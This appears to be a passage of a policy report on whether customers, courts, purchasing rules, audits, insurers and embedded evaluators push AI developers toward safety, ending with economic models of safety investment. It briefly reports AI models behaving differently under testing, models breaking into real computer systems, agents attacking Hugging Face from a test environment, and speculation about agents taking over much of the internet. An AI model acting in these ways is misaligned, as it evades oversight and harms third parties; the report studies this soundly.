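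The case for the weapons limit is stronger than that for the surveillance limit. A developer probably knows better than its customer how its model fails, so Anthropic was well placed to judge that Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons. Whether surveillance law is adequate is more a question for legislators. Even so, the government's argument is a reason for the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which everyone agreed it could do, but not a reason to make a defence contractor stop using Claude for its payroll.

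### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
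| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic shapes how Claude works, whatever its motives |
| Position in late November | Designation set aside | Designation in force; petition for rehearing pending |

The government weakened its case in California. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it. Testing isn't a complete safeguard because models increasingly behave differently in tests, but this is true of every supplier's models.

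The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to the updates. The judges wrote that the Pentagon can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", and Anthropic influences each new version through training. They accepted that Anthropic probably meant well but held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

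On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The California ruling protects Anthropic's sales to most of the civilian agencies that had cut it off.

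### Other customers and rival developers

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, many of them worried about being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. Trade associations told the district court that contractors had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Claude.

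Anthropic's overall sales more than doubled in the second quarter, so they don't show the damage. The government argued that the company's higher valuation meant it had suffered little. Judge Lin replied that her injunction of March 26 had restored the earlier position, so the company's growth doesn't show what the full ban would have done. In its October prospectus, Anthropic still warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Nolan reports that Anthropic also expected some customers to ask for extra contractual protection.

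OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. Some OpenAI employees joined Google employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic. The Pentagon also planned to use Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on classified and unclassified networks, according to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

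Replacing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had ordered. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit, which ran out in early September. On September 11, the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Switching was evidently difficult even for a buyer that treated the move as a matter of national security.

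The episode may have taught other developers that restricting military use is dangerous. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. CCIA represents technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court, so it has a stake in the question. Showing whether developers gave up limits out of fear would require comparing their military terms before and after February.

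### Permitted uses and release dates

The dispute affected which uses of AI the military could buy. Anthropic had already accepted offensive hacking and some intelligence collection before the dispute began, and it gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks. It kept the last two and lost the work, and the Pentagon got broader rights by changing suppliers. The court record doesn't establish whether the military has used any model for the two purposes Anthropic prohibited.

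There is no comparable evidence about release dates. The negotiations that Judge Lin describes were about terms of use, and neither side asked for an earlier launch or a shorter test. But limits on use are among a developer's safeguards, particularly where it believes the model is unreliable, so dropping one exposes third parties to more risk even if the release date doesn't change.

The Pentagon presses for speed elsewhere. Its January strategy directs officials to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning imperfect control over what models do. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements not set by statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible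 obstacles.

The 30 days start once a model is on public sale, so the target shortens the Pentagon's checks rather than the developer's. It could still encourage earlier releases indirectly. Tunguz estimates that a frontier model typically leads for 41 days. If so, a buyer that approves models in 30 days could use the leading model for the last 11 days of its lead, while a buyer that takes a year would always get it too late. Faster approval would therefore give the leading developer some advantage in military sales. The strategy also calls for systems whose parts can be replaced quickly, which would make it easier to leave a developer that falls behind. The effect on launch dates is probably slight, because military sales are so small compared with commercial ones.

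Government agencies still wanted the best model after the ban. In April, less than two months after Trump's order, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model. Judge Lin saw this as a sign that the government didn't really fear sabotage. It also supports the idea that buyers reward new capabilities, since agencies sought a new model from a company the president had told them to stop using.

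In 2026, the government changed release dates by restricting GPT-5.6 and interrupting sales of Fable 5. These actions kept models away from buyers, and the government wasn't acting as a customer when it took them.

### The budget office's purchasing memoranda

Civilian agencies buy AI under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In April 2025, OMB replaced the previous administration's rules with two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. In December 2025, it added a third, M-26-04, to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI".

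| Rule | What it requires | What it drops | Effect on waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 (use) | Testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact AI | Earlier duties to check for discrimination and, where practicable, let people opt out | Agencies must test before use, but can grant waivers |
| M-25-22 (purchase) | Contract terms on data, ownership and changing supplier; preference for American AI | The 2024 purchasing memorandum | Aims at faster buying but sets no deadline for approving a model |
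| M-26-04 (language models) | Terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality; basic documents about the model | No major safety check | Some extra paperwork |
| FedRAMP 20x (cloud security) | Largely automated evidence that a service is secure | The need for an agency sponsor and much of the written documentation | Weeks instead of a year or more, by the programme's own account |

AI counts as high-impact under M-25-21 when its output is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety, such as refusing a benefit. The agency has to test such a system before using it and give people a way to appeal. It does this after the developer has released the model, so the requirements delay a particular use but not the release. They give developers some reason to test more, because an agency can approve a system more easily if the supplier provides good test results.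 But the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, so it wouldn't have settled the argument over autonomous weapons.

M-25-22 deals mostly with the buyer's own interests. A supplier may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent, and agencies should make sure they can move their data elsewhere. Making it easier to switch suppliers strengthens competition, which could reward either a safer model or a newer one. M-26-04 is closer to a test of the model's behaviour, but the behaviour it covers is political bias. It requires suppliers to provide their acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's capabilities and limits, but the leading developers already publish most of this.

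### Faster security approval for cloud services

A cloud service normally needs approval from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, before an agency puts its data there. The traditional procedure required a company to find a sponsoring agency, document hundreds of security controls and pay an independent assessor to check them. Claude received approval at the programme's highest level in June 2025, more than a year after the first version of Claude 3 went on sale.

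FedRAMP began a faster route, 20x, in 2025. Companies that use it no longer need a sponsor, and software gathers much of the evidence that used to fill long documents. That August, the programme began prioritising AI assistants for federal workers. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, reported in 2025 that its reviews were taking about five weeks, down from more than a year. That figure excludes the months a company may spend preparing.

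The shorter wait doesn't necessarily weaken security, because automated checks can run every day, while a written description may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. But the change removes some human scrutiny, and automated checks find only the problems they were designed to detect.

Neither route tests what a frontier model might help a user do. FedRAMP checks whether a service protects the government's data, for instance by controlling who can log in. A model that gives good advice on making a biological weapon could pass if its servers were secure. The approval also covers a service rather than a single model, so a developer can usually add a new model without starting again. Faster approval therefore helps new developers enter the federal market more than it speeds up the next model from an approved developer.

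Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, requires a federal department to complete and publish an impact assessment before it uses a system that makes or supports decisions about people. Systems with greater effects need outside review and more human involvement. A department that licenses proprietary software must also keep the right to test it. Like M-25-21, the directive regulates when a department can use a system, not when a developer can sell a model. Outsiders have to take less on trust than under M-25-21, because they can read the assessment.

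### What corporate buyers can copy

A company can put most of these purchasing terms into its own contracts. It can require that new models be available within 30 days, forbid training on its data, ask for test results or rely on a shared approval, much as companies already do in private security reviews. It can also ask for looser safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention complained that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to make the model usable. A drug company whose prompts were refused could have made a similar request.

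No company can designate a supplier a national security risk, order thousands of other firms to stop dealing with it, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it sell on the company's terms. A bank can stop buying Claude and tell its contractors not to use Claude on its projects, but competing banks that agreed to boycott Anthropic might break antitrust law. A corporate buyer's main threat is to stop spending money, so to have much influence it has to be a very large customer or one of many with the same complaint.

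Anthropic could partly meet the demands of customers who disliked its storage rule, and they won new terms. The Pentagon had far stronger powers than these customers but failed to remove either of the two limits it opposed, which Anthropic described as essential to its founding purpose.

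## Security reviews, standards and insurance as conditions of sale

In April 2025, JPMorgan Chase's security chief, Patrick Opet, publicly told the bank's software suppliers to stop putting new features ahead of security. He wrote that competition among them "often results in rushed product releases" (Alger, 2025, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. CISO writes open letter to third-party suppliers*). According to the four-link argument, business customers cause this kind of haste, but here one of the world's largest was objecting to it. If enough buyers made security a condition of sale, AI developers would have a commercial reason to take more care before release.

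### What JPMorgan asked for

*An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025) is about software as a service, meaning programs that run on the supplier's computers and that customers use over the internet. Most companies also buy frontier models this way. Opet wanted suppliers to build security in or turn it on by default. He also called for safer connections between suppliers' products and customers' systems, and asked security specialists to work together to prevent abuse of those connections.

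The connections matter because they carry permissions. If a bank lets an AI assistant read its internal documents, a thief who breaks into the supplier may be able to read them without attacking the bank. According to CeFPro Connect, Opet thought the traditional practice of walling off a company's systems might no longer be enough, and wanted better ways to authorise access and detect intruders. Such controls would also limit the harm from AI agents that exceed their instructions. An agent that can read only one folder and can't send e-mail can do little damage, whether a criminal has taken it over or its training has gone wrong.

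*Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reported that the letter was much discussed at the RSA Conference, one of the largest gatherings in cybersecurity, and for months afterwards. One software supplier replied in TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience* that the warning was no great surprise to many in the industry, since criminals were already turning from well-defended large companies to their suppliers.

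There is less sign that requirements for suppliers have changed. JPMorgan Chase updated its list of minimum controls for suppliers in December 2025, but the accompanying log, *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025), records no changes to the document as a whole. The previous log, from a month before the letter, recorded none either. Individual controls may still have become stricter, and the bank may have pressed suppliers in private. Mark Townsend, a software executive whom Alger interviewed, thought that other customers would have to make the same demands before much changed.

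JPMorgan must also have been among the large American banks that Anthropic consulted about Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but that consultation was about data storage and did not delay Fable 5.

### What a supplier review asks for

Most large buyers put their demands into a questionnaire, which the supplier answers and backs up with documents. The security questions are much the same as for any online software. They cover who can see the customer's data, how the supplier encrypts it, which other companies handle it, and how soon the supplier will report a breach. For an AI model, buyers also tend to ask whether the supplier trains on their data, how much notice it gives before retiring a version, and what stops an outsider from tricking the model into revealing private files. They may want accuracy test results, though many prefer to run their own tests.

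The length of these reviews varies. A tool that handles no sensitive data might pass in a couple of weeks, while a bank that wants to connect a model to customers' accounts can easily need several months. Much of that time is spent waiting for answers and negotiating the contract. LexisNexis says AI adoption has lagged in regulated industries because of compliance and data-handling rules.

As with FedRAMP, a company's approval normally covers the supplier's service, so a new model seldom needs another review, and the reviewer may never look at the model employees use a year later. Fable 5 was unusual because Anthropic changed the data terms along with the model, so customers' lawyers reviewed the contract again.

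### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

Letting every customer inspect their systems would be expensive, so suppliers pay an outside auditor and show customers the result. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report, which an independent accounting firm writes using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the supplier can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the supplier's controls were suitably designed on a particular date, and for a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Most suppliers commission a new Type 2 report each year.

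"Accuracy of processing" here means only that the system handles data completely and as intended, and this is what the auditor checks. The auditor does not check whether a model gives sound legal advice or could help someone build a weapon. The supplier decides which of its systems the report covers.

Townsend pointed out that a supplier may show customers its SOC 2 report and a yearly penetration test, in which hired hackers try to break in, but a lot can happen inside its systems over a year. A year is even longer relative to the time a frontier model stays in use. Models on Vercel's gateway have a half-life of six weeks, and at that rate a model would keep only about 0.2% of its traffic after a year (2^(−52/6) ≈ 0.002). An annual report can still be useful because staff, passwords and servers change more slowly than the models.

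ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, addresses the risks of AI more directly. It applies to a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines by which it develops or uses AI. The company must assess its AI risks, consider how its systems affect individuals and society, choose controls and audit itself. An independent certification body then checks that it does so. Certificates normally last three years, with a smaller audit each year in between.

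ISO/IEC 42001 is broader than most of what buyers ask for because it requires companies to consider society, including people outside the contract. But the company largely decides how much risk is acceptable, and the auditor checks whether it used a sound procedure to decide. Two developers could hold the same certificate even if one tests a model for three days and the other for three months. Certification also doesn't guarantee that a developer's models will never break into real computer systems. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025 and disclosed three such break-ins by its models eighteen months later.

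Neither document is specific to a model, so a developer doesn't need a new one before each launch. The main delay is for new companies that want to sell to large customers but have no record for an auditor to examine. For established developers, certificates probably speed up sales, because the customer's security team has fewer questions.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have more reason than most buyers to examine a supplier closely, since they pay when something goes wrong, and their interest in suppliers is growing. Third-party risks accounted for 31% of cyber insurance claims in 2024, according to a figure from the insurer Resilience reported by CeFPro Connect. These were mostly ordinary failures and breaches at suppliers, so the figure is weak evidence about AI, but it explains why an insurer might ask a company which suppliers' software it relies on.

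Some insurers have begun to limit their coverage of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion that would remove almost any use of AI from several kinds of professional and management liability coverage. When an insurer adopts such wording, its client bears the excluded losses. The client may then use AI less, or ask the developer to accept liability in the contract.

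Others sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for certain losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the product first, so the supplier has to show that it works. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company goes further by linking insurance for AI agents to its own certificate, AIUC-1. A careful company can get better terms under these arrangements, much as companies that avoided Microsoft's web server paid one insurer lower premiums before the worms of 2001.

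Insurance is a much weaker incentive to prevent catastrophes because policies have limits. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has a policy that pays up to $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $500,000. If longer testing halved the chance, expected damage would fall by $50 million a year, while the developer's premium might fall by about $250,000. A developer that looked only at its premium would skip any test costing more than that. Anthropic has warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so higher limits would probably not fully solve the problem.

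An insurer could in principle refuse to cover a model until its developer had tested it for longer. This would delay a release only if the developer needed the policy and could neither find another insurer nor carry the risk itself. Anthropic has enough cash to carry a lot of risk. A hospital that loses its cover for AI errors has less choice, so an insurer's refusal is more likely to delay the hospital's use of the model than the model's sale to other customers.

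### Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic itself proposed the most ambitious outside check of 2026. In September, its chief executive promised outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models behave, including during training.

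On September 18, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing safeguards and assessing whether models act as their developer intends. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

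Accenture is also a large customer of Anthropic. In December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 staff on Claude and set up a business group with Anthropic to help other companies adopt it (Anthropic, 2025). That made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest enterprise customers, according to Fudzilla. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither was available yet.

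AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter published on the day of the announcement, set a stricter test. Evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer, a condition Accenture does not meet. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

How much the conflict matters depends on how much each company needs the other. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose the work. It is also a customer Anthropic wouldn't want to lose, so its complaints might be hard to ignore. The greater worry is the business of selling Claude to other companies, because a report that a model was unsafe could scare off the clients Accenture is helping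 to adopt it.

Later arrangements involved more organizations. By mid-October, Anthropic had given employee-like access to a team from METR and was working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

Giving evaluators access has not settled who controls their findings. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", yet Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over publication to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). In the case of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic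 removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if the aim is to slow the race. Without that evidence, however, a bank reading the assessment has to take much of it on trust.

Rules on evaluators' independence also have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum offers its standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to formalise such conditions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1's employment check overlooks recent jobs and pending offers, and that the standard can't stop a developer from rewarding a favourable result with future access. The last problem is hard to fix with any standard while developers choose their own evaluators.

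### Whether customers asked for evaluators

Amodei gave two reasons for his promise, neither of them about customers: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could cause harm nobody had asked for. He thought a more capable group might take over much of the internet within 6–12 months. Anthropic presented the Accenture agreement as a step towards keeping the promise.

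The closest evidence of pressure from buyers is a general remark in Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), which lists "companies", without naming any, alongside regulators and researchers as pressing developers to make their models safe and reliable. The evidence of political pressure is clearer. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI cited the same accord when it signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors' access falls short of what Sam Altman had promised.

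Customers probably had more influence on the choice of Accenture than on the decision to have evaluators. *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Accenture knows how businesses use AI in practice. A familiar consulting firm may also reassure company boards more than a small research group would, which would have been useful to Anthropic in the weeks before its share sale. Accenture's willingness to invest $1 billion of its own money suggests that it expects to be paid for such evaluations later, most likely by its existing clients.

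Amodei has long hoped that AI companies would compete on safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". This can work only if customers, or someone else, reward the safer company. By September he no longer thought such competition was enough, and he called on governments to require other developers to accept evaluators too. In November he set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

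### Which harms these conditions address

Buyers set the strictest conditions on risks where they would suffer the loss themselves. Their conditions cover data leaks thoroughly and unreliable output fairly well, but do much less to address models that escape their developer's control or misuse that harms third parties.

| Condition | Who checks, and how often | Harms it mainly addresses | Likely effect on timing |
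|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier review | The customer, before buying and sometimes at renewal | Leaked data; unreliable output | Delays that customer's adoption |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm, usually each year | Leaked data; service failures | Can delay a new supplier's first large sales |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body, each year | Potentially all four, to a depth the company largely chooses | None at each launch |
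| Insurance | The insurer, before issuing or renewing a policy | Unreliable output; leaked data | Can limit a customer's use |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff, continuously | Misuse; loss of control | Could give the developer reasons to wait |

Unreliability and loss of control overlap, which helps the case for buyers. An agent that deletes a customer's records against instructions is both unreliable and, on a small scale, out of control. A bank that insists on narrow permissions, a record of every action and a way to switch the agent off is addressing both problems. A developer that builds these features for banks can also use them on its own agents. They may fail against a far more capable model that hides what it is doing, but the developer is still better prepared for having built them.

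Of all the conditions, a demand for reliable output seems most likely to delay a launch. Companies such as Harvey and Shopify tried GPT-5.2 before OpenAI released it. If they had found it kept misreading contracts, OpenAI would have had a good commercial reason to wait. Security reviews rarely give developers such a reason, because each customer can postpone its own purchase while others buy. For example, Fable 5 stayed on sale while customers who refused Anthropic's storage rule waited.

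Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, early enough to affect its launch. Amodei described their role as verifying, assessing and reporting, which leaves the decision with Anthropic. An evaluator's warning could still be awkward to ignore if the public or the board heard about it. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks developers to let evaluators speak directly to their boards.

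A customer's security condition could delay a frontier model only if it applied to that model in particular and enough revenue depended on it. Suppose banks that supply 30% of a developer's revenue refused to use any new model until an outside team had tested it for a month. The developer could still launch on the first day for the customers who supply the other 70%. The condition would delay the release itself only if the developer preferred to launch for everybody at once or feared the embarrassment of selling a model that banks would not use. Even without a delay, the month of testing might protect the banks, and the results could lead the developer to correct the model for everyone.

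### Protecting model weights

Security work for customers can also protect people who never buy a model. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, retrain it to answer forbidden requests and pass it on. Controls that keep intruders away from customers' data, such as secure logins, prompt patching and alerts about unusual downloads, make this theft harder too. The servers that run a hosted model must hold a copy of its weights, so a SOC 2 audit of those servers examines some of the protection around the weights, even if customers care only about their own files.

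A developer can strengthen its servers while it trains a model, so buyers who require strong security may increase the safety margin without delaying the release. Paying customers also make the cost of that security easier to justify, which would be hard if only outsiders benefited.

How much a customer's audit reduces the risk of theft depends on where else the developer keeps the weights. Developers also keep weights on research systems, including those of unreleased models, and the audit may not cover these systems. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from the servers that customers use and a 10% chance of stealing them from the research systems. If the two are independent, the overall chance is 11.8%. Halving the risk on the customer servers lowers it only to 10.9%, while halving the risk on the research systems lowers it to 6.9%. According to the summary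 in SC Magazine UK's *JPMorgan CISO*, Opet complained that suppliers pursued market share at the expense of security. A developer concerned only with market share would put most of its security effort into the systems that customers inspect.

Monitoring has a similar limit. The tools that detect a bank's stolen login can also reveal an attack on somebody else, but customers' wish for secrecy can hinder monitoring, as zero data retention did for Fable. OpenAI took a week to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. No customer's data were at stake there, and customers had no reason to ask what OpenAI could see.

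## Economic models and experiments on who pays for safety

Any protection that customers' security conditions give outsiders is mostly a by-product of protecting the customers. How much outsiders benefit depends on who loses money when an AI system fails, who can prevent the failure and who collects the savings. Economists have begun to model these questions, and a behavioural experiment from July 2026 provides some evidence on how people choose between speed and safety when a rival may overtake them.

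### One supplier and its competing customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy considers one supplier of an AI model and several competing firms that build the model into their services. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot. The chatbot lowers their costs, but it sometimes gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then loses reputation or pays a fine. The supplier loses nothing directly and cares about accidents only because agencies will pay more for a safer chatbot.

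The companies act in this order, each looking ahead to the later steps:

1. The supplier decides how much to invest in safety training.
2. Each customer bargains with the supplier over its fee.
3. Each customer decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The customers decide how much to produce and compete for consumers.

Tsoy measures investment by the amount of training data. The supplier's data help every customer, but they fit each customer's work less well than data the customer collects itself. If the supplier's level is n and a customer adds k, that customer's safety level is

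k + n^ρ,

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the supplier's training transfers to customers' tasks. The supplier's level starts at 1, which stands for the safety the model has before any extra training. For each unit a customer produces, accidents cost it b divided by its safety level raised to the power β. A higher b means costlier accidents, and a higher β means that training reduces them faster.

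If bargaining fails, the customer does without AI. The supplier and the customer split the customer's gain from using the AI model, and the supplier's share is its bargaining power, φ. With a flat subscription fee and φ = 0.5, a supplier that saves a customer $100 can raise the fee by $50.

### An example with ten customers

Each customer aims for a target safety level,

k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

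where A measures how strongly its profit depends on its costs and λ is the price of data. The customer adds whatever the supplier's training leaves missing. Suppose data cost the supplier and the customers the same, and there are m customers who pay subscriptions. As long as customers still have a gap to fill, the supplier chooses

n = (mφρ)^(1/(1−ρ)).

The level that would maximise the whole industry's profit, if customers kept following the same rule, is

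n = (mρ)^(1/(1−ρ)).

With 10 customers, φ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the supplier invests (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 6.25, a quarter of the industry's optimum of (10 × 0.5)² = 25. These formulas apply only if neither investment is enough to bring customers to their safety target. This condition holds with β = 1 and a target of 8, because the supplier's training gives each customer a safety level of 2.5 at the lower investment and 5 at the higher one.

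The supplier stops at 6.25 units of data because it receives only half of the benefit. Going to 25 would require another 18.75 units. Each of the ten customers could then collect 2.5 units less, saving 25 units in total, but the supplier would recover only 12.5 of them through higher fees. It would therefore lose 6.25 units, even though the industry would gain 6.25 overall.

Customers make up the difference. They each add 5.5 units when the supplier invests 6.25, and would each add 3 if it invested 25, so the chatbot's safety level is 8 either way. The supplier's underinvestment raises the industry's total cost from 54 units to 60.25 and shifts much of it to customers.

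Customers also aim for more safety than would be best for the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins bookings from its rivals, but those bookings are no gain to the industry. The size of this effect depends on how easily consumers switch between agencies, which Tsoy measures on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.5, a supplier and customers who coordinated everything to maximise their joint profit would choose a safety level of about 4.3, roughly half of what competition produces. If they also counted consumers' gains from lower prices, the best level would be about 7.75. Competition therefore comes close to the best result for the companies and their consumers together, though this calculation leaves out any harm that accidents do to consumers.

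Tsoy finds that suppliers invest less if they charge by the token, as AI developers usually do for business use. A token fee raises the cost of everything the customer produces, so the customer loses business to its rivals and has less to share with the supplier. In the example, the supplier's investment would fall from 6.25 to about 4.1. The supplier's investment also doesn't depend on how costly accidents are, as long as customers make up the rest of the target. If accidents became twice as expensive, the target would rise from 8 to 11.3 and customers would pay for all of the increase.

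### When a weak safety rule backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a similar chain with one supplier and one customer. Each further unit of safety costs the customer more than the last, so the customer adds a fixed amount to whatever the supplier provides. If the supplier does less, the customer doesn't make up the difference, and the final product is less safe.

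In Laufer and colleagues' main example, the supplier and the customer each contribute 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50, and each earns 0.1875. A regulator then requires the customer, but not the supplier, to reach at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the supplier now knows that the customer must reach it even without help. If they split revenue evenly, the supplier would contribute nothing and the customer would earn almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues assume that the two companies bargain for the highest combined profit. The companies therefore agree to give the supplier 88% of revenue, which is enough to keep it contributing. Safety falls to 0.49, the supplier's profit nearly doubles to 0.37 and the customer's falls to zero.

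Safety can fall by more than the drop from 0.50 to 0.49. If the revenue split were fixed at half each, a required minimum just above 0.375 would cut safety by about a quarter, because the supplier would stop investing and leave the customer to comply. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of their one-customer game where the supplier and customer share revenue and safety is the only quality that matters, some weak minimum lowers safety.

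Setting minimums for both companies works much better. If the supplier must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without any rule. A promise alone could not achieve this, because the customer moves last and would gain by adding less safety than it had agreed to. An enforceable contract could have the same effect. A bank that makes its supplier meet a safety minimum, and accepts one itself, might therefore do more good than a bank that only tightens its own checks.

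Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards do not backfire. In the ten-customer example, a minimum below 8 changes nothing, because customers already reach 8 on their own. A minimum of 10 raises safety to 10, again entirely at the customers' expense. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Whether customers can make up for a supplier's neglect at a reasonable price probably matters most in practice. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its cancellation rules, but it would struggle to retrain a model that tends to deceive its users.

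### Harms that customers neither bear nor can fix

In Tsoy's model, the supplier's underinvestment does little damage because customers lose money from accidents and can prevent them with their own training. Neither condition holds for many of the worst harms from frontier models. A travel agency can't stop a criminal from using the same model to break into a hospital's computers, and usually loses nothing when that happens.

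The same formulas can extend the example to such cases. The table uses ten customers and the same costs as before, and changes only what customers can do and how much of the harm they bear.

| Case | Supplier's level | Each customer adds | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers bear the harm and can add training | 6.25 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Same, with the supplier at the industry's optimum | 25 | 3 | 8 |
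| Customers bear the harm but can't add training | 29.5 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Customers bear 1% of the harm | 1.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| No extra training by anyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If customers bear the harm but can't reduce it, the supplier invests much more because customers will pay for protection they can't provide themselves. Safety still falls by about a third. If customers bear only 1% of the harm, their ability to reduce it makes little difference. The level of safety they aim for falls to a tenth of its earlier value, below the level the model starts with, so they add no safety themselves and the supplier can charge very little for improving it.

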